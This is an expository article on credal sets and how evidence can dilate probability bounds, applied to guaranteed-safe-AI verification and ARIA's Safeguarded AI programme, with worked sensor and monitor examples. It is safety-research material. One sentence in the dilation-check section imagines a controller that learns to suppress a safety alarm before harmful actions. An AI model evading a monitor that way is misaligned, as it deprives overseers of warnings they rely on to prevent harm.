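# Dilation and composition of credal-set risk bounds in AI safety guarantees

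## Credal sets, risk bounds and the AI safety designs that use them

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, usually closed and convex, that are all considered possible. A set is convex if any weighted average of two members is also a member. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, and statisticians, economists and engineers use credal sets when they lack the evidence to settle on a single distribution. Some AI safety researchers hope to use them to prove, before anyone deploys an AI system, that the probability of serious harm stays below a limit. Such a proof needs a probability model of the world in which the system will act, and for much of that world no single model can be trusted. The researchers therefore propose to prove the limit for every model in a credal set.

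An upper bound on risk derived from a credal set can rise whatever the evidence turns out to be, and upper bounds for the separate parts of a system may yield only a very loose bound for the whole. Both effects follow from a few definitions.

### Lower and upper probability

Write K for the credal set and A for an event, such as "the controller injures someone this year". The lower probability of A is the smallest value that any member of K gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. In the notation of Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, slightly simplified:

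L(A) = inf { P(A) : P in K }

U(A) = sup { P(A) : P in K }

Here, inf and sup can be read as minimum and maximum. The lower probability L and the upper probability U determine each other, because U(A) = 1 − L(not A). A safety engineer can therefore work with upper probabilities alone, and a risk bound is a stated upper limit on U(harm).

When there are only two outcomes, harm and no harm, a credal set amounts to an interval of probabilities for harm. Suppose there are two models of an industrial controller. The chance of harm is 1% under the high-risk model and 0.2% under the low-risk model, and the credal set contains both models and every mixture of them. Then L(harm) = 0.002 and U(harm) = 0.01, while the probability of no harm ranges from 0.99 to 0.998.

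Adding the mixtures changes neither the lower nor the upper bound. Miranda illustrates this in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* with an urn of ten balls. Only twelve compositions of the urn are consistent with the prices a contestant will pay for bets on it, and those twelve give the same bounds as the convex set of all their mixtures.

With three or more outcomes, the intervals no longer capture all the information in the credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses an urn of ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but in every member of the set they add up to exactly 2/3. The intervals omit this constraint, so someone who has only the intervals and adds their upper limits to bound the probability of "blue or yellow"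 gets 4/3.

### Updating a credal set

When evidence B arrives, the generalized Bayes rule conditions every member of K on B by ordinary Bayesian updating and takes the extremes again:

L(A | B) = inf { P(A and B) / P(B) : P in K }

U(A | B) = sup { P(A and B) / P(B) : P in K }

The ratio is undefined for a member that gives B probability zero. Gong and Meng report that some statisticians avoid this case by requiring L(B) > 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead drops those members. Under either convention, a member that gave B a probability of one in a billion stays in the set after B happens, and counts as much as a member that gave B a high probability.

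This example applies the rule to a controller with a sensor that reads either "alarm" or "quiet". In both models, the sensor reads "alarm" in 90% of the cases that would lead to harm and in 5% of the others. In the high-risk model, the probability of harm after an alarm is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15.4%. The same method gives the other entries.

| | Before any reading | After "alarm" | After "quiet" |
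|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk model | 1% | 15.4% | 0.11% |
| Low-risk model | 0.2% | 3.5% | 0.02% |

Only the two original models need to be updated, because the results for their mixtures fall between theirs. *Uncertainty measures* (2021) notes that this works for any credal set with finitely many extreme points. An alarm raises the interval and widens it to about twelve percentage points, while a reading without an alarm narrows it to less than a tenth of a point. This is roughly how one would want evidence to affect the interval, but it depends on the two models agreeing about the sensor.

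### Guaranteed safe AI

In AI safety, such bounds are used mainly in a family of designs that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call guaranteed safe AI. They argue that current testing finds failures but doesn't bound them. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users bypassed its precautions within a day of release. The paper proposes that AI systems instead come with a quantitative guarantee, produced by three components.

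The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. For a self-driving car, it would cover other road users, the weather, the road layout and the car's hardware. It must include every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, should err on the side of including too much.

The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. It might require that the car obey traffic law and that the probability of a collision stay below some limit. Dalrymple and colleagues want the limit to reflect society's tolerance for risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

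The verifier checks whether the AI system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model. At best, it produces a formal proof. It may instead produce a proven upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges to such a bound as computing time grows.

In the formal version of the definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. A footnote lists a credal set and a single distribution among the permitted cases. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule that chooses actions based on past observations) and a world model. The system meets the definition if the verifier's result for that number falls in a permitted range.

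Dalrymple and colleagues identify handling both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty as a key challenge for the world model. Bayesian uncertainty is expressed with probabilities, such as the chance of a fault in a sensor with a long service record, while Knightian uncertainty has no probabilities attached. A credal set can represent both, because each member is an ordinary probability distribution and no probabilities are assigned to the members themselves.

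### Why a designer would want a set

One reason is a shortage of data. Suppose the controller has completed 300 test runs without a failure. The best-fitting failure rate is zero, which is implausible. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) rates each candidate model by how well it explains the data compared with the best-fitting one. A failure rate r produces 300 failure-free runs with probability (1 − r)^300. If the designer keeps every r for which this probability is at least 5% of the best fit's, the credal set runs from 0 to about 1%. With 3,000 failure-free runs, it would stop at about 0.1%.

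The designer chooses the 5% cut-off, and a 1% cut-off would raise the first ceiling from 1% to 1.5%, so even a set built from data depends partly on judgment. Building one also takes less computation than it used to. Earlier methods usually trained an ensemble of networks, while *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works on large pretrained models such as CLIP, which links images with text. However, these are credal sets over a classifier's predictions, which are very different from a credal model of a power grid.

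People are harder to model, because more data may not help. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, and remark that such a model would itself be a general AI. They propose a nondeterministic world model instead, which includes a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must establish safety for all of them. Dalrymple (2024) argues more generally in *Safeguarded AI* that some spaces of possibilities do not come with a probability measure, or even with a natural way to define "uniform" over them. A designer who spreads probability evenly over such a space makes an assumption without noticing it.

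A credal set can also contain rival models, since experts may offer two accounts of an epidemic or an electricity market that fit the record about equally well. The alternative is to weight the models and average them, which the definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows. For the high-risk and low-risk models of the controller discussed earlier, equal weights give an average risk of 0.6%, which passes a limit of 0.8%. The credal set fails that limit because the high-risk model exceeds it. Using the set discards any evidence for the equal weights, but without such evidence the controller passes the averaged test only because of an arbitrary choice. A single far-fetched model can determine the bound for the whole set, so the bound depends heavily on who can add models and on what grounds.

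These reasons support different readings of the set. With rival models, it is natural to suppose that one of them is right but nobody knows which. Miranda describes this reading as sensitivity analysis. The worst case is then one fixed model throughout. A person whose behaviour is nondeterministic may act differently from one day to the next, perhaps in reaction to the AI, so the worst case can change from step to step. The two readings can therefore give quite different bounds over a year, even if the interval for a single step is the same.

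### What a bound promises

A risk bound is sound if no distribution in the credal set gives harm a probability above it. It is tight if it equals the upper probability, so lowering it would make it unsound. For the controller, whose upper probability of harm is 1%, a bound of 5% is sound but loose, a bound of 1% is sound and tight, and a bound of 0.5% is unsound. A bound of 100% is sound but vacuous, since it rules nothing out. The sum in the marble example is also vacuous, because it gives a bound of 4/3 on a probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway. The true figure is 2/3.

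A list of bounds can sometimes be seen to be loose without examining the underlying set. Suppose one team puts an upper bound of 2% on the probability of a coolant leak, and another puts an upper bound of 1% on the probability of "a leak or a fire". Both bounds may be sound, but a leak cannot be more probable than a leak or a fire, so the first bound can be lowered to 1%. Theorists call a collection of bounds coherent when no such tightening is possible, and Miranda describes natural extension, a general procedure that tightens the bounds as far as the stated bounds imply.

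Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. A sound bound on the probability of failure appears at level 9, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. They define soundness in terms of the true probability, so a bound is sound only as far as the world model is right. They also give a simple way to account for model error. If a policy provably meets its specification over n steps, and the model has probability at most ε of being wrong at each step, then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε of one in ten thousand and 10,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

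The paper considers the objection that the world is too complicated for such guarantees. Part of its reply is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is limited. That seems right, but the scheme then depends on how fast the guarantees weaken. A designer who widens the credal set at every doubtful point may end up with a risk bound of 100%, which is sound but uninformative.

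A risk bound also depends on when it is calculated. An advance bound covers a whole policy and is calculated before any run-time evidence arrives, while a conditional bound takes into account evidence already seen. Suppose the operators keep the controller running whatever the sensor reads. The advance bound on harm is 1% and the conditional bound after an alarm is 15.4%, and both are correct. A regulator with a 1% limit would approve this policy if the limit applied to the advance bound. If it applied to the conditional bound, the policy would exceed the limit on the roughly 6% of runs in which the alarm sounds. If the operators instead shut the plant down at every alarm, and shutting down averts the harm, the advance bound falls to 0.1%, because harm now requires a missed warning.

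The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI bounds the risk of a policy as a whole, which makes it an advance bound. But the same literature also includes proposals for checks during operation. Dalrymple's thesis describes a verifier that must certify each action before the system takes it, which requires a new conditional bound each time.

### What ARIA asked for

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) turned these ideas into a funding programme, Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. In his programme thesis, he calls for a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe course of events stays below a set percentage for every one of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

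In April 2024 ARIA invited proposals for the underlying mathematics, with up to £3.5 million for the first year. The call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), states that even probabilistic uncertainty "lacks sufficient epistemological humility". Following a suggestion by the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, it asks for descriptions that define whole classes of probabilistic models. A system counts as correct only if the probability of harm from deploying it stays within a societal risk criterion under every model in the class. In credal-set terms, the upper probability of harm must not exceed the limit.

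The call lists three kinds of uncertainty that a world model should be able to combine: probability, nondeterminism and partiality (the possibility that a process never delivers a result). It describes credal sets as "an elegant baseline combination" of probability and nondeterminism, which leaves room for something richer.

The call for research also specifies that world models should be composable, "critically, potentially of heterogeneous kinds". For example, a designer might have to combine a differential equation for a transmission line with a queueing model of a repair crew. The call describes several ways of joining models: a system may switch between modes, such as normal running and emergency; two systems may run side by side and have to agree at a shared boundary; or the behaviour of one system may set the parameters of another. The designer would need to know how each of these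 affects the risk bounds, which the call does not explain.

One of the difficulties already appears in Dalrymple's thesis, which records that the standard mathematical structure for mixing probability with nondeterminism is not commutative, so the order of two apparently unrelated steps can change the result. For example, if a program tosses a fair coin and then makes an unconstrained choice of heads or tails, the choice may depend on the toss, and the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1. If the program makes the choice before the toss, the probability of a match is exactly one half.

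The programme has since changed course in several respects, but the second version of its thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), still calls for a framework that supports both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Ammann places imprecise probabilistic models at the far end of a frontier she calls "scope", beyond deterministic and ordinary probabilistic models, so two years on ARIA still treats them as a goal.

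The value of such a bound depends on how it changes with new evidence and how it combines with bounds on other modules. If the models disagree about how a sensor works, the interval for harm can widen on every possible reading, an effect statisticians call dilation. This did not happen with the sensor above because both models agreed on how it worked. For combining bounds, Dalrymple and colleagues mention two redundant components that each fail with probability at most 1/n, and bound the chance of both failing at 1/n², provided the failures are independent. If nobody knows whether they are, the best sound bound is 1/n. For components that each fail at most once in a thousand runs, the bound is then one in a thousand instead of one in a million.

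## How evidence can widen a risk bound whatever it shows

A signal dilates an event if every possible reading of the signal widens the event's probability interval. Write A for the event and let B stand for any of the possible readings, exactly one of which will occur. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, define dilation by the condition

L(A | B) < L(A) ≤ U(A) < U(A | B) for every reading B.

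They also require L(B) > 0. An operator who knows the credal set can tell in advance that looking at the signal will widen the interval.

The condition requires both ends of the interval to move. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, call this strict dilation, but they also count cases where only one end moves on each reading as dilation. The weaker version matters for safety because, in a credal set built from failure-free test runs, the lower probability of harm is zero and can't fall any further. Strict dilation is then impossible, but the risk bound may still rise on every reading.

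### Two coins

In the classic example, one coin is fair and the other has an unknown bias. The second coin lands heads with some probability q, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and the two tosses are independent. Before anyone looks, the probability that the coins match is

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½,

whatever q is. Every member of the credal set agrees on one half. Now the fair coin turns out to be heads. The coins match only if the second coin is also heads, which has probability q, so the interval for a match is now 0 to 1. If the fair coin is tails, the probability of a match is 1 − q, and the interval is again 0 to 1. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) uses a two-coin example of this kind and remarks that either the first estimate looks too precise or the second too imprecise, or both.

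The fair coin carries no information about the second coin. But once it lands heads, "the coins match" means the same as "the second coin is heads", about which nothing was known. The effect doesn't require complete ignorance. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen replace the second coin with an event that has probability 0.1 in one model and 0.9 in another. Seeing how the fair coin lands then widens the probability of a match from exactly one half to an interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

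Pedersen and Wheeler work through an older version by the statistician Peter Walley, in which both tosses are fair but the second may depend on the first in some unknown way. It may always match the first toss, always differ from it, or do anything in between. Before the second toss is seen, the probability that the first landed heads is exactly one half. Afterwards, it can be anywhere from 0 to 1. This version is closer to a safety monitor because the uncertainty is about how the observation relates to the event.

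### A monitor with an unknown relation to harm

Suppose the probability of harm from a plant is exactly 1%. A monitor shows an amber or a blue light, each half of the time, and nobody knows how the lights relate to harm. Let x be the probability of "harm and amber". It lies between 0 and 0.01, since harm under an amber light can't be more probable than harm. Then

P(harm | amber) = x / 0.5 = 2x

P(harm | blue) = (0.01 − x) / 0.5 = 0.02 − 2x

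Each of these ranges from 0 to 2%.

| | Before the light | After amber | After blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm occurs under amber (x = 0.01) | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Light unrelated to harm (x = 0.005) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| All harm occurs under blue (x = 0) | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Interval over all x | exactly 1% | 0% to 2% | 0% to 2% |

In each of the first three rows, the two conditional probabilities average to 1%, as the laws of probability require. The 2% after amber and the 2% after blue come from different rows, and no distribution gives both. An engineer can correctly report a risk bound of 2% after either light. But averaging those two bounds gives 2% for the plant as a whole, twice the 1% that every distribution in the credal set gives.

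The effect is more extreme when one reading is rare. Let amber appear only 1% of the time. The probability of "harm and amber" still ranges from 0 to 0.01, so

P(harm | amber) = x / 0.01, which ranges from 0 to 1

P(harm | blue) = (0.01 − x) / 0.99, which ranges from 0 to about 0.0101

At one extreme, amber appears exactly when harm is coming, and at the other, all the harm happens under blue. The average risk is 1% in both distributions (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 in the first and 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.0101 in the second). Averaging the worst case for amber (1) and the worst case for blue (0.0101) with the same weights again gives about 2%.

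If harm has probability h and a reading has probability q, the bound after that reading is h/q, capped at 100%. Halving q doubles the bound, up to that cap, so a monitor with enough different readings can make the bound vacuous after every one of them.

In the discussion printed with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis argued that dilation reveals uncertainty that was already there. He noted that the probability of A can be precise while the joint probability of A and the signal is not, so someone who looks only at A misses the imprecision. This fits the monitor example, where the 1% was exact but x could be anything in its range.

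### Effects that resemble dilation

Many intervals widen after only one of the possible readings, as the controller's did after an alarm. This is not dilation, because the operator could not know in advance whether the interval would widen. An interval that gets longer after every reading also does not dilate if it shifts so that it no longer contains the old one, say from 1–2% to 5–8%. Pelessoni and Vicig (2021), in *Dilation properties of coherent Nearly-Linear models*, use the broader term "imprecision increase" for any interval that is at least as long after every reading.

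Inertia is the failure of a vacuous interval to narrow. Suppose the probability of harm from the controller could be anything from 0 to 1, while its sensor works as before. Members of the credal set that assign harm a probability of 0 or 1 keep that value after any reading, whether quiet or an alarm, so the interval stays at 0 to 1 even after a thousand quiet readings. The sensor is good and is modeled the same way throughout the set, so the starting set is the only cause. Dilation, by contrast, can start from a precise estimate, as with the monitor.

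Stewart and Nielsen define distention, which concerns the whole credal set instead of one event. A signal distends a credal set if the greatest distance between its members grows on every reading, where the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For the monitor with equally frequent lights, the greatest distance is 0.02 before the light and 0.02 after either colour, so the light dilates the probability of harm without distending the set. Stewart and Nielsen also give an example with two models and four outcomes in which the distance grows from 1/10 to 1/6 on one reading and to 3/28 on the other, yet no event dilates. Distention would matter to a designer who wants guarantees for many events at once, but only dilation matters for a single harm event.

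Gong and Meng define contraction, the opposite of dilation, as the interval becoming narrower whatever the reading. They argue that anyone unsettled by dilation should be just as unsettled by contraction. Contraction can't happen under the generalized Bayes rule, at least for a closed credal set and a signal with finitely many readings. Some member of the set gives harm its upper probability, and that member's conditional probabilities average to this value, so at least one of them is as high or higher. No signal therefore lowers the risk bound on all of its readings. For a different family of statistical procedures, *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) proves that a procedure that contracts fails a reliability condition the paper calls validity.

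### When a signal dilates harm

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. Their results use the ratio

S = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

If S is 1, the event and the reading are independent under P. If S is above 1, the reading makes the event more probable, and if S is below 1, less probable. The set of members of the credal set for which S equals 1 is called the surface of independence.

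If a signal dilates harm, a closed, convex credal set must meet this surface for every reading of the signal. Let P be the member that gives the lowest probability of harm after amber. That probability is below L(harm), and P(harm) is at least L(harm), so amber makes harm less probable under P. By the same argument, amber makes harm more probable under the member that gives the highest probability of harm after amber. As a mixture of these two members shifts from the first to the second, S moves continuously from below 1 to above 1, so some mixture has S equal to 1. That mixture is in the set because the set is convex.

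This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Seidenfeld and Wasserman show that dilation occurs if, for every reading, some member with P(A) = L(A) has S below 1 and some member with P(A) = U(A) has S above 1. Each reading then lowers the first member's probability of A below L(A) and raises the second's above U(A).

For the monitor, the two conditions coincide because every member of the credal set gives harm probability 1% and so is at both ends of the interval. Dilation occurs if and only if amber makes harm more probable under one member and less probable under another. The controller's sensor in the previous section can't dilate the interval for harm, because an alarm makes harm more probable under both models and all their mixtures, so the credal set never meets the surface of independence.

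If the original probability of harm is itself an interval, the amount of dependence matters as well as its direction. Wasserman and Seidenfeld work out the case of two models and their mixtures. Under model P harm is less probable and amber makes it less probable still, while under model Q harm is more probable and amber makes it more so. Let γ be the size of the difference between P(A and B) and P(A) × P(B), and assume it is the same for Q. Dilation occurs exactly when

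γ / max{P(not B), Q(not B)} > Q(A) − P(A).

If a light is amber half the time, the left side is how far a reading shifts each model's probability of harm. Suppose that probability is 0.9% under P and 1.1% under Q, a gap of 0.2 percentage points.

| Shift caused by a reading | Interval before | After amber | After blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 0.9% to 1.1% | 0.5% to 1.5% | 0.7% to 1.3% |
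| 0.1 points | 0.9% to 1.1% | 0.8% to 1.2% | exactly 1.0% |

The larger shift causes dilation. With the smaller shift, amber widens the interval, but blue makes the two models' estimates equal. The risk of dilation therefore rises with uncertainty about the dependence, relative to uncertainty about harm. Engineers who narrow their estimate of the harm rate without studying the monitor make dilation more likely.

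### A characterisation and its repair

The 1993 results did not settle cases that met the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler offered a condition meant to cover them all. Dilation was supposed to occur exactly when two requirements held for every reading. A had to be negatively correlated with the reading under every member whose conditional probability of A was close enough to the lowest, and positively correlated with it under every member whose conditional probability of A was close enough to the highest.

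Both requirements are necessary for dilation but not sufficient. *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2021) gives a credal set consisting of two models and their mixtures.

| | P(A) | P(A given first reading) | P(A given second reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 0.625 | 0.273 | 0.923 |
| Model 1 | 0.250 | 0.833 | 0.056 |

The first reading changes the interval for A from 0.250 to 0.625 into 0.273 to 0.833. The lower end has risen, so this isn't dilation. But the new lower end comes from model 0, which originally gave A probability 0.625, so under that model the reading counts heavily against A, as the condition requires. The other parts of the condition hold too. The condition doesn't guarantee dilation because it compares each model's new probability with that model's own original probability, whereas dilation depends on the lowest and highest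 original probabilities in the whole set.

Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, accepted the counterexample and repaired the condition by replacing P(A) in the ratio S with L(A) at the lower end and U(A) at the upper end. The new condition is correct but adds little to the definition, because P(A and B) / (L(A) × P(B)) is below 1 exactly when P(A | B) is below L(A). Wasserman and Seidenfeld had already given an exact condition for two-valued signals in 1994. Nielsen and Stewart explain that the 2014 proof covered only a special case of it, in which the same member gives both the lowest original probability and the lowest conditional one.

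Pedersen and Wheeler also use the counterexample to show that dilation isn't symmetric. The first reading has a probability between 0.25 and 0.46. Learning that A occurred widens this range to between 0.20 and 0.83, and learning that A didn't occur widens it to between about 0.06 and 0.89. So A dilates the reading even though the reading doesn't dilate A. A condition stated only in terms of correlation could not capture this asymmetry, because correlation is symmetric.

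### Credal sets built around a best guess

Many credal sets contain the distributions near some best guess P0, and they respond very differently to evidence depending on how "near" is defined. Each member of an ε-contamination set is a mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to P0 and weight ε to an arbitrary distribution. A total variation set contains every distribution that assigns each event a probability within ε of P0's. A pari-mutuel set contains every distribution that assigns each event at most (1 + δ) times its probability under P0.

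Pelessoni and Vicig give a simple test that covers all three, provided the relevant bounds are not 0 or 1. A signal dilates A, if one allows an end of the interval to stay still, exactly when

L(A) ≤ P0(A | not B) ≤ U(A) for every reading B.

A two-valued signal reads either B or "not B". If the best guess for A stays inside the original interval on both readings, the signal dilates A. Dilation therefore occurs with weak signals but not strong ones, and it always occurs when the signal is irrelevant to A under P0.

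In a density ratio set, every member keeps the odds between any two outcomes within a factor of k of the best guess's odds. The table compares such a set with an ε-contamination set. In both, the best guess gives harm a probability of 1%. The last two columns use the controller's sensor, which alarms in 90% of harmful cases and 5% of others.

| | Before | After either reading of an irrelevant light | After "alarm" | After "quiet" |
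|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, ε = 0.5% | 0.995% to 1.495% | 0.990% to 1.985% | 14.2% to 22.1% | 0.11% to 0.64% |
| Density ratio, k = 2 | 0.50% to 1.98% | 0.50% to 1.98% | 8.3% to 26.7% | 0.05% to 0.21% |

The irrelevant light, which shows each colour half of the time, dilates harm in the contamination set. The arbitrary part of the mixture may put all its weight on whichever reading occurs, so that reading favours the arbitrary part over the best guess. If P0 gives the reading probability p, the weight of the arbitrary part rises from ε to

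ε / (ε + (1 − ε) × p).

For this kind of set, the weight is also the length of the interval for harm. A reading with p = 1% raises it from 0.5% to 33%. Even with a good sensor, the interval gets longer on any reading to which P0 assigns a probability below 1. A quiet reading lengthens it slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53 points, but also lowers the risk bound from about 1.5% to 0.64%. A safety engineer would welcome that reading, so the interval's length is a poor guide to whether a signal is useful.

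The irrelevant light does not affect the density ratio set. If P0 gives harm probability p, the upper probability is kp / (kp + 1 − p), and the same formula holds after a reading, with the new value of p. The values of p across the possible readings average to the original p, so on at least one reading p stays the same or falls. The upper probability then also stays the same or falls, so dilation can't occur.

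Wasserman and Seidenfeld consider sets of distributions around the uniform distribution on an interval. They prove that among all such sets that meet a natural symmetry condition, only density ratio sets are immune to dilation, so whether a set dilates depends on its shape rather than its size.

Density ratio sets can't represent a monitor whose relation to harm is completely unknown. At one extreme of that example, harm under a blue light has probability zero, while a best guess that treats the light as irrelevant gives it half a percent, so no finite factor k bounds the ratio between them. The sets' immunity to dilation therefore comes from assuming a limit on how far the relation between signal and harm can stray from the best guess. That assumption may be justified for a well-tested sensor, but hardly for one nobody has studied.

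### How much an interval dilates, and what data do to it

Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman proposed measuring the extent of dilation by the smallest increase in the interval's length across all readings, and Pelessoni and Vicig apply this measure to a wider family of credal sets. For the monitor with equally frequent lights, the extent is 2 percentage points. When amber appears only 1% of the time, the extent is about 1 point, even though amber makes the interval vacuous. A small extent therefore doesn't mean that every reading is harmless, and an engineer should also look at the largest increase.

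For a signal whose relation to harm is unknown, the most useful data are records of which reading came before each case of harm. Suppose the operators have records of 100 harmful runs of the monitored plant, and amber came before 50 of them. A standard 95% interval for the long-run share of harmful runs preceded by amber is about 40% to 60%. If the credal set keeps only shares in that range, the probability of harm after either light is between 0.8% and 1.2%, and the extent of dilation falls from 2 percentage points to 0.4. With 10,000 harmful runs split evenly, it would be about 0.04 points. The extent is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of harmful runs, but it doesn't reach zero while the data are consistent with amber being linked to either more or less harm.

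The dilation disappears if the data show whether amber signals a higher or lower probability of harm. If amber came before 70 of the 100 harmful runs, the interval for that share is about 60% to 78%. The probability of harm is then about 1.2% to 1.6% after amber and 0.4% to 0.8% after blue. These calculations need harmful runs, and for serious harms there may be none. Near misses and simulated failures could take their place, but then the designer must argue that the monitor responds to them as it would to actual harmful runs.

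Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that a more precise starting set also helps limit dilation. They divide the range of an unknown rate between 0 and 1 into k equal intervals and give each interval probability 1/k, leaving open how that probability is spread within it. The evidence is the result of a single yes-or-no trial. With ten intervals, their condition implies dilation only for the two middle ones, which run from 0.4 to 0.6. With a hundred, it implies dilation only for the two that run from 0.49 to 0.51. The affected part of the range shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

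Dilation on one observation can also be followed by eventual agreement. Stewart and Nielsen note that the models in their matching example can still converge as evidence accumulates. But Herron and his co-authors warned that long-run behaviour is not always a useful guide to the short run. For example, convergence after ten thousand readings doesn't help a monitor that must trigger a shutdown on its first.

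### A check for a given credal set and signal

Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that dilation is hard to rule out in general. If a credal set leaves the probability of even one event imprecise, adding independent coins with known odds guarantees that some event in the enlarged model will dilate. That event may be contrived, such as "the coins match". An engineer only needs to know whether the signal in use dilates the probability bounds on the harm named in the safety specification.

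If the credal set has finitely many extreme points, a spreadsheet is enough to check for dilation. Each row lists one extreme point's probability of harm before the signal and after each reading. The lowest and highest entries in each column are the endpoints of that column's interval. As before, mixtures need no rows. The signal strictly dilates harm if every reading's column has a lower minimum and a higher maximum than the pre-signal column.

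The table below applies the check to the controller. The first two rows are the models from the previous section. The third adds a dead sensor, whose alarms are unrelated to harm. The fourth adds a reversed sensor, which alarms in 5% of harmful cases and 90% of harmless ones.

| | Before | After "alarm" | After "quiet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, working sensor | 1% | 15.4% | 0.11% |
| Low risk, working sensor | 0.2% | 3.5% | 0.02% |
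| High risk, dead sensor | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| High risk, reversed sensor | 1% | 0.06% | 8.8% |
| Interval from the first three rows | 0.2% to 1% | 1% to 15.4% | 0.02% to 1% |
| Interval from all four rows | 0.2% to 1% | 0.06% to 15.4% | 0.02% to 8.8% |

The reversed sensor causes dilation. A wiring fault could reverse a sensor, and so could a controller that learned to suppress the alarm before harmful actions. The dead sensor doesn't cause dilation, but it keeps a quiet reading from lowering the risk bound below 1%. The most helpful evidence would be a test that ruled out the table's fourth row, because that would end the dilation, while a better estimate of the harm rate would not.

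A credal set may instead come as a list of linear constraints, such as "harm has probability at most 1%", with too many extreme points to list. The engineer first finds L(A) and U(A), then solves two problems for each reading B:

maximise P(A and B) − U(A) × P(B) over the credal set

minimise P(A and B) − L(A) × P(B) over the credal set

If every reading has positive lower probability, the signal strictly dilates A exactly when every maximum is positive and every minimum is negative. Both expressions are linear in P, so standard linear programming software can find these maxima and minima. A signal with n readings needs 2n + 2 such calculations, two of them for L(A) and U(A).

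The maxima matter most for a risk bound. If they are all positive, the bound rises on every reading, whatever happens to the lower probability. This condition also covers credal sets where L(harm) is zero, which a check for strict dilation would wrongly pass as safe.

If the check finds dilation, merging some of the readings may not remove it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that in a contamination set, whenever a signal with many readings dilates an event, at least one way of grouping those readings into two also dilates it. A more detailed sensor sometimes helps more. If even one of its readings rules out harm completely, the risk bound falls to zero on that reading, so the signal no longer dilates harm.

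## Whether dilation is a defect of credal sets

A designer who finds that a signal dilates harm may have modelled the plant badly, or may have modelled it well and discovered an inconvenient fact about it. Some philosophers go further and argue that credal sets should give way to single distributions, because a rational way of representing uncertainty could not let an interval widen under every possible outcome of the evidence. They have two arguments, one about consistency between today's beliefs and tomorrow's, and one about the value of free evidence.

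### The painted coin

The philosopher Roger White published the argument from consistency in 2010. Topey retells White's example in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* with two characters, Jack and Mark. Mark knows that Jack's coin is fair. He has no idea whether some claim p is true, but Jack knows. Jack paints the coin so that Mark can't tell heads from tails, writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, and tells Mark that the true one is on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "p" facing up.

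Mark now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true, so he must assign both the same probabilities. Before the toss, his interval for p was 0 to 1, while his probability for heads was exactly one half. It seems wrong for his interval for p to change, because the toss was no evidence about p. Under the generalized Bayes rule, his probability for heads widens instead, to the interval from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if "not p" had landed facing up, so the toss dilates his probability for heads.

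White objects that this violates the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Roughly, someone who knows what probability they will give a claim tomorrow should give it that probability today. Topey notes that the principle fails for people who expect to forget things or to reason badly. Mark expects neither. Applied to the monitor example, with amber and blue equally frequent, the argument runs:

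1. Whichever light appears, the engineer's interval for harm will be 0% to 2%.
2. An engineer who knows what interval they will rationally hold tomorrow should hold it today.
3. An interval of 0% to 2% after amber is the same belief about harm as an interval of 0% to 2% after blue.
4. The engineer's interval should therefore be 0% to 2% today.

But the engineer knows that the probability of harm is exactly 1%, just as Mark knows that the coin is fair. White concludes that the credal set is at fault and prefers the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Mark would then start with a probability of one half for p, and the toss would change nothing. The engineer would likewise treat the light as unrelated to harm.

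### Whether the evidence is relevant

Mark's wide interval seems absurd partly because the writing on a fair coin seems to have no bearing on whether it landed heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the writing is irrelevant only to someone who gives p a probability of exactly one half. A person who is 90% sure of p and sees "p" facing up should be 90% sure of heads. This feels odd even though it is ordinary conditioning on a single distribution. According to the encyclopedia, Hart and Titelbaum (2015) suggest that the strangeness arises because people have poor intuitions about learning an "if and only if" statement, even when every probability is precise.

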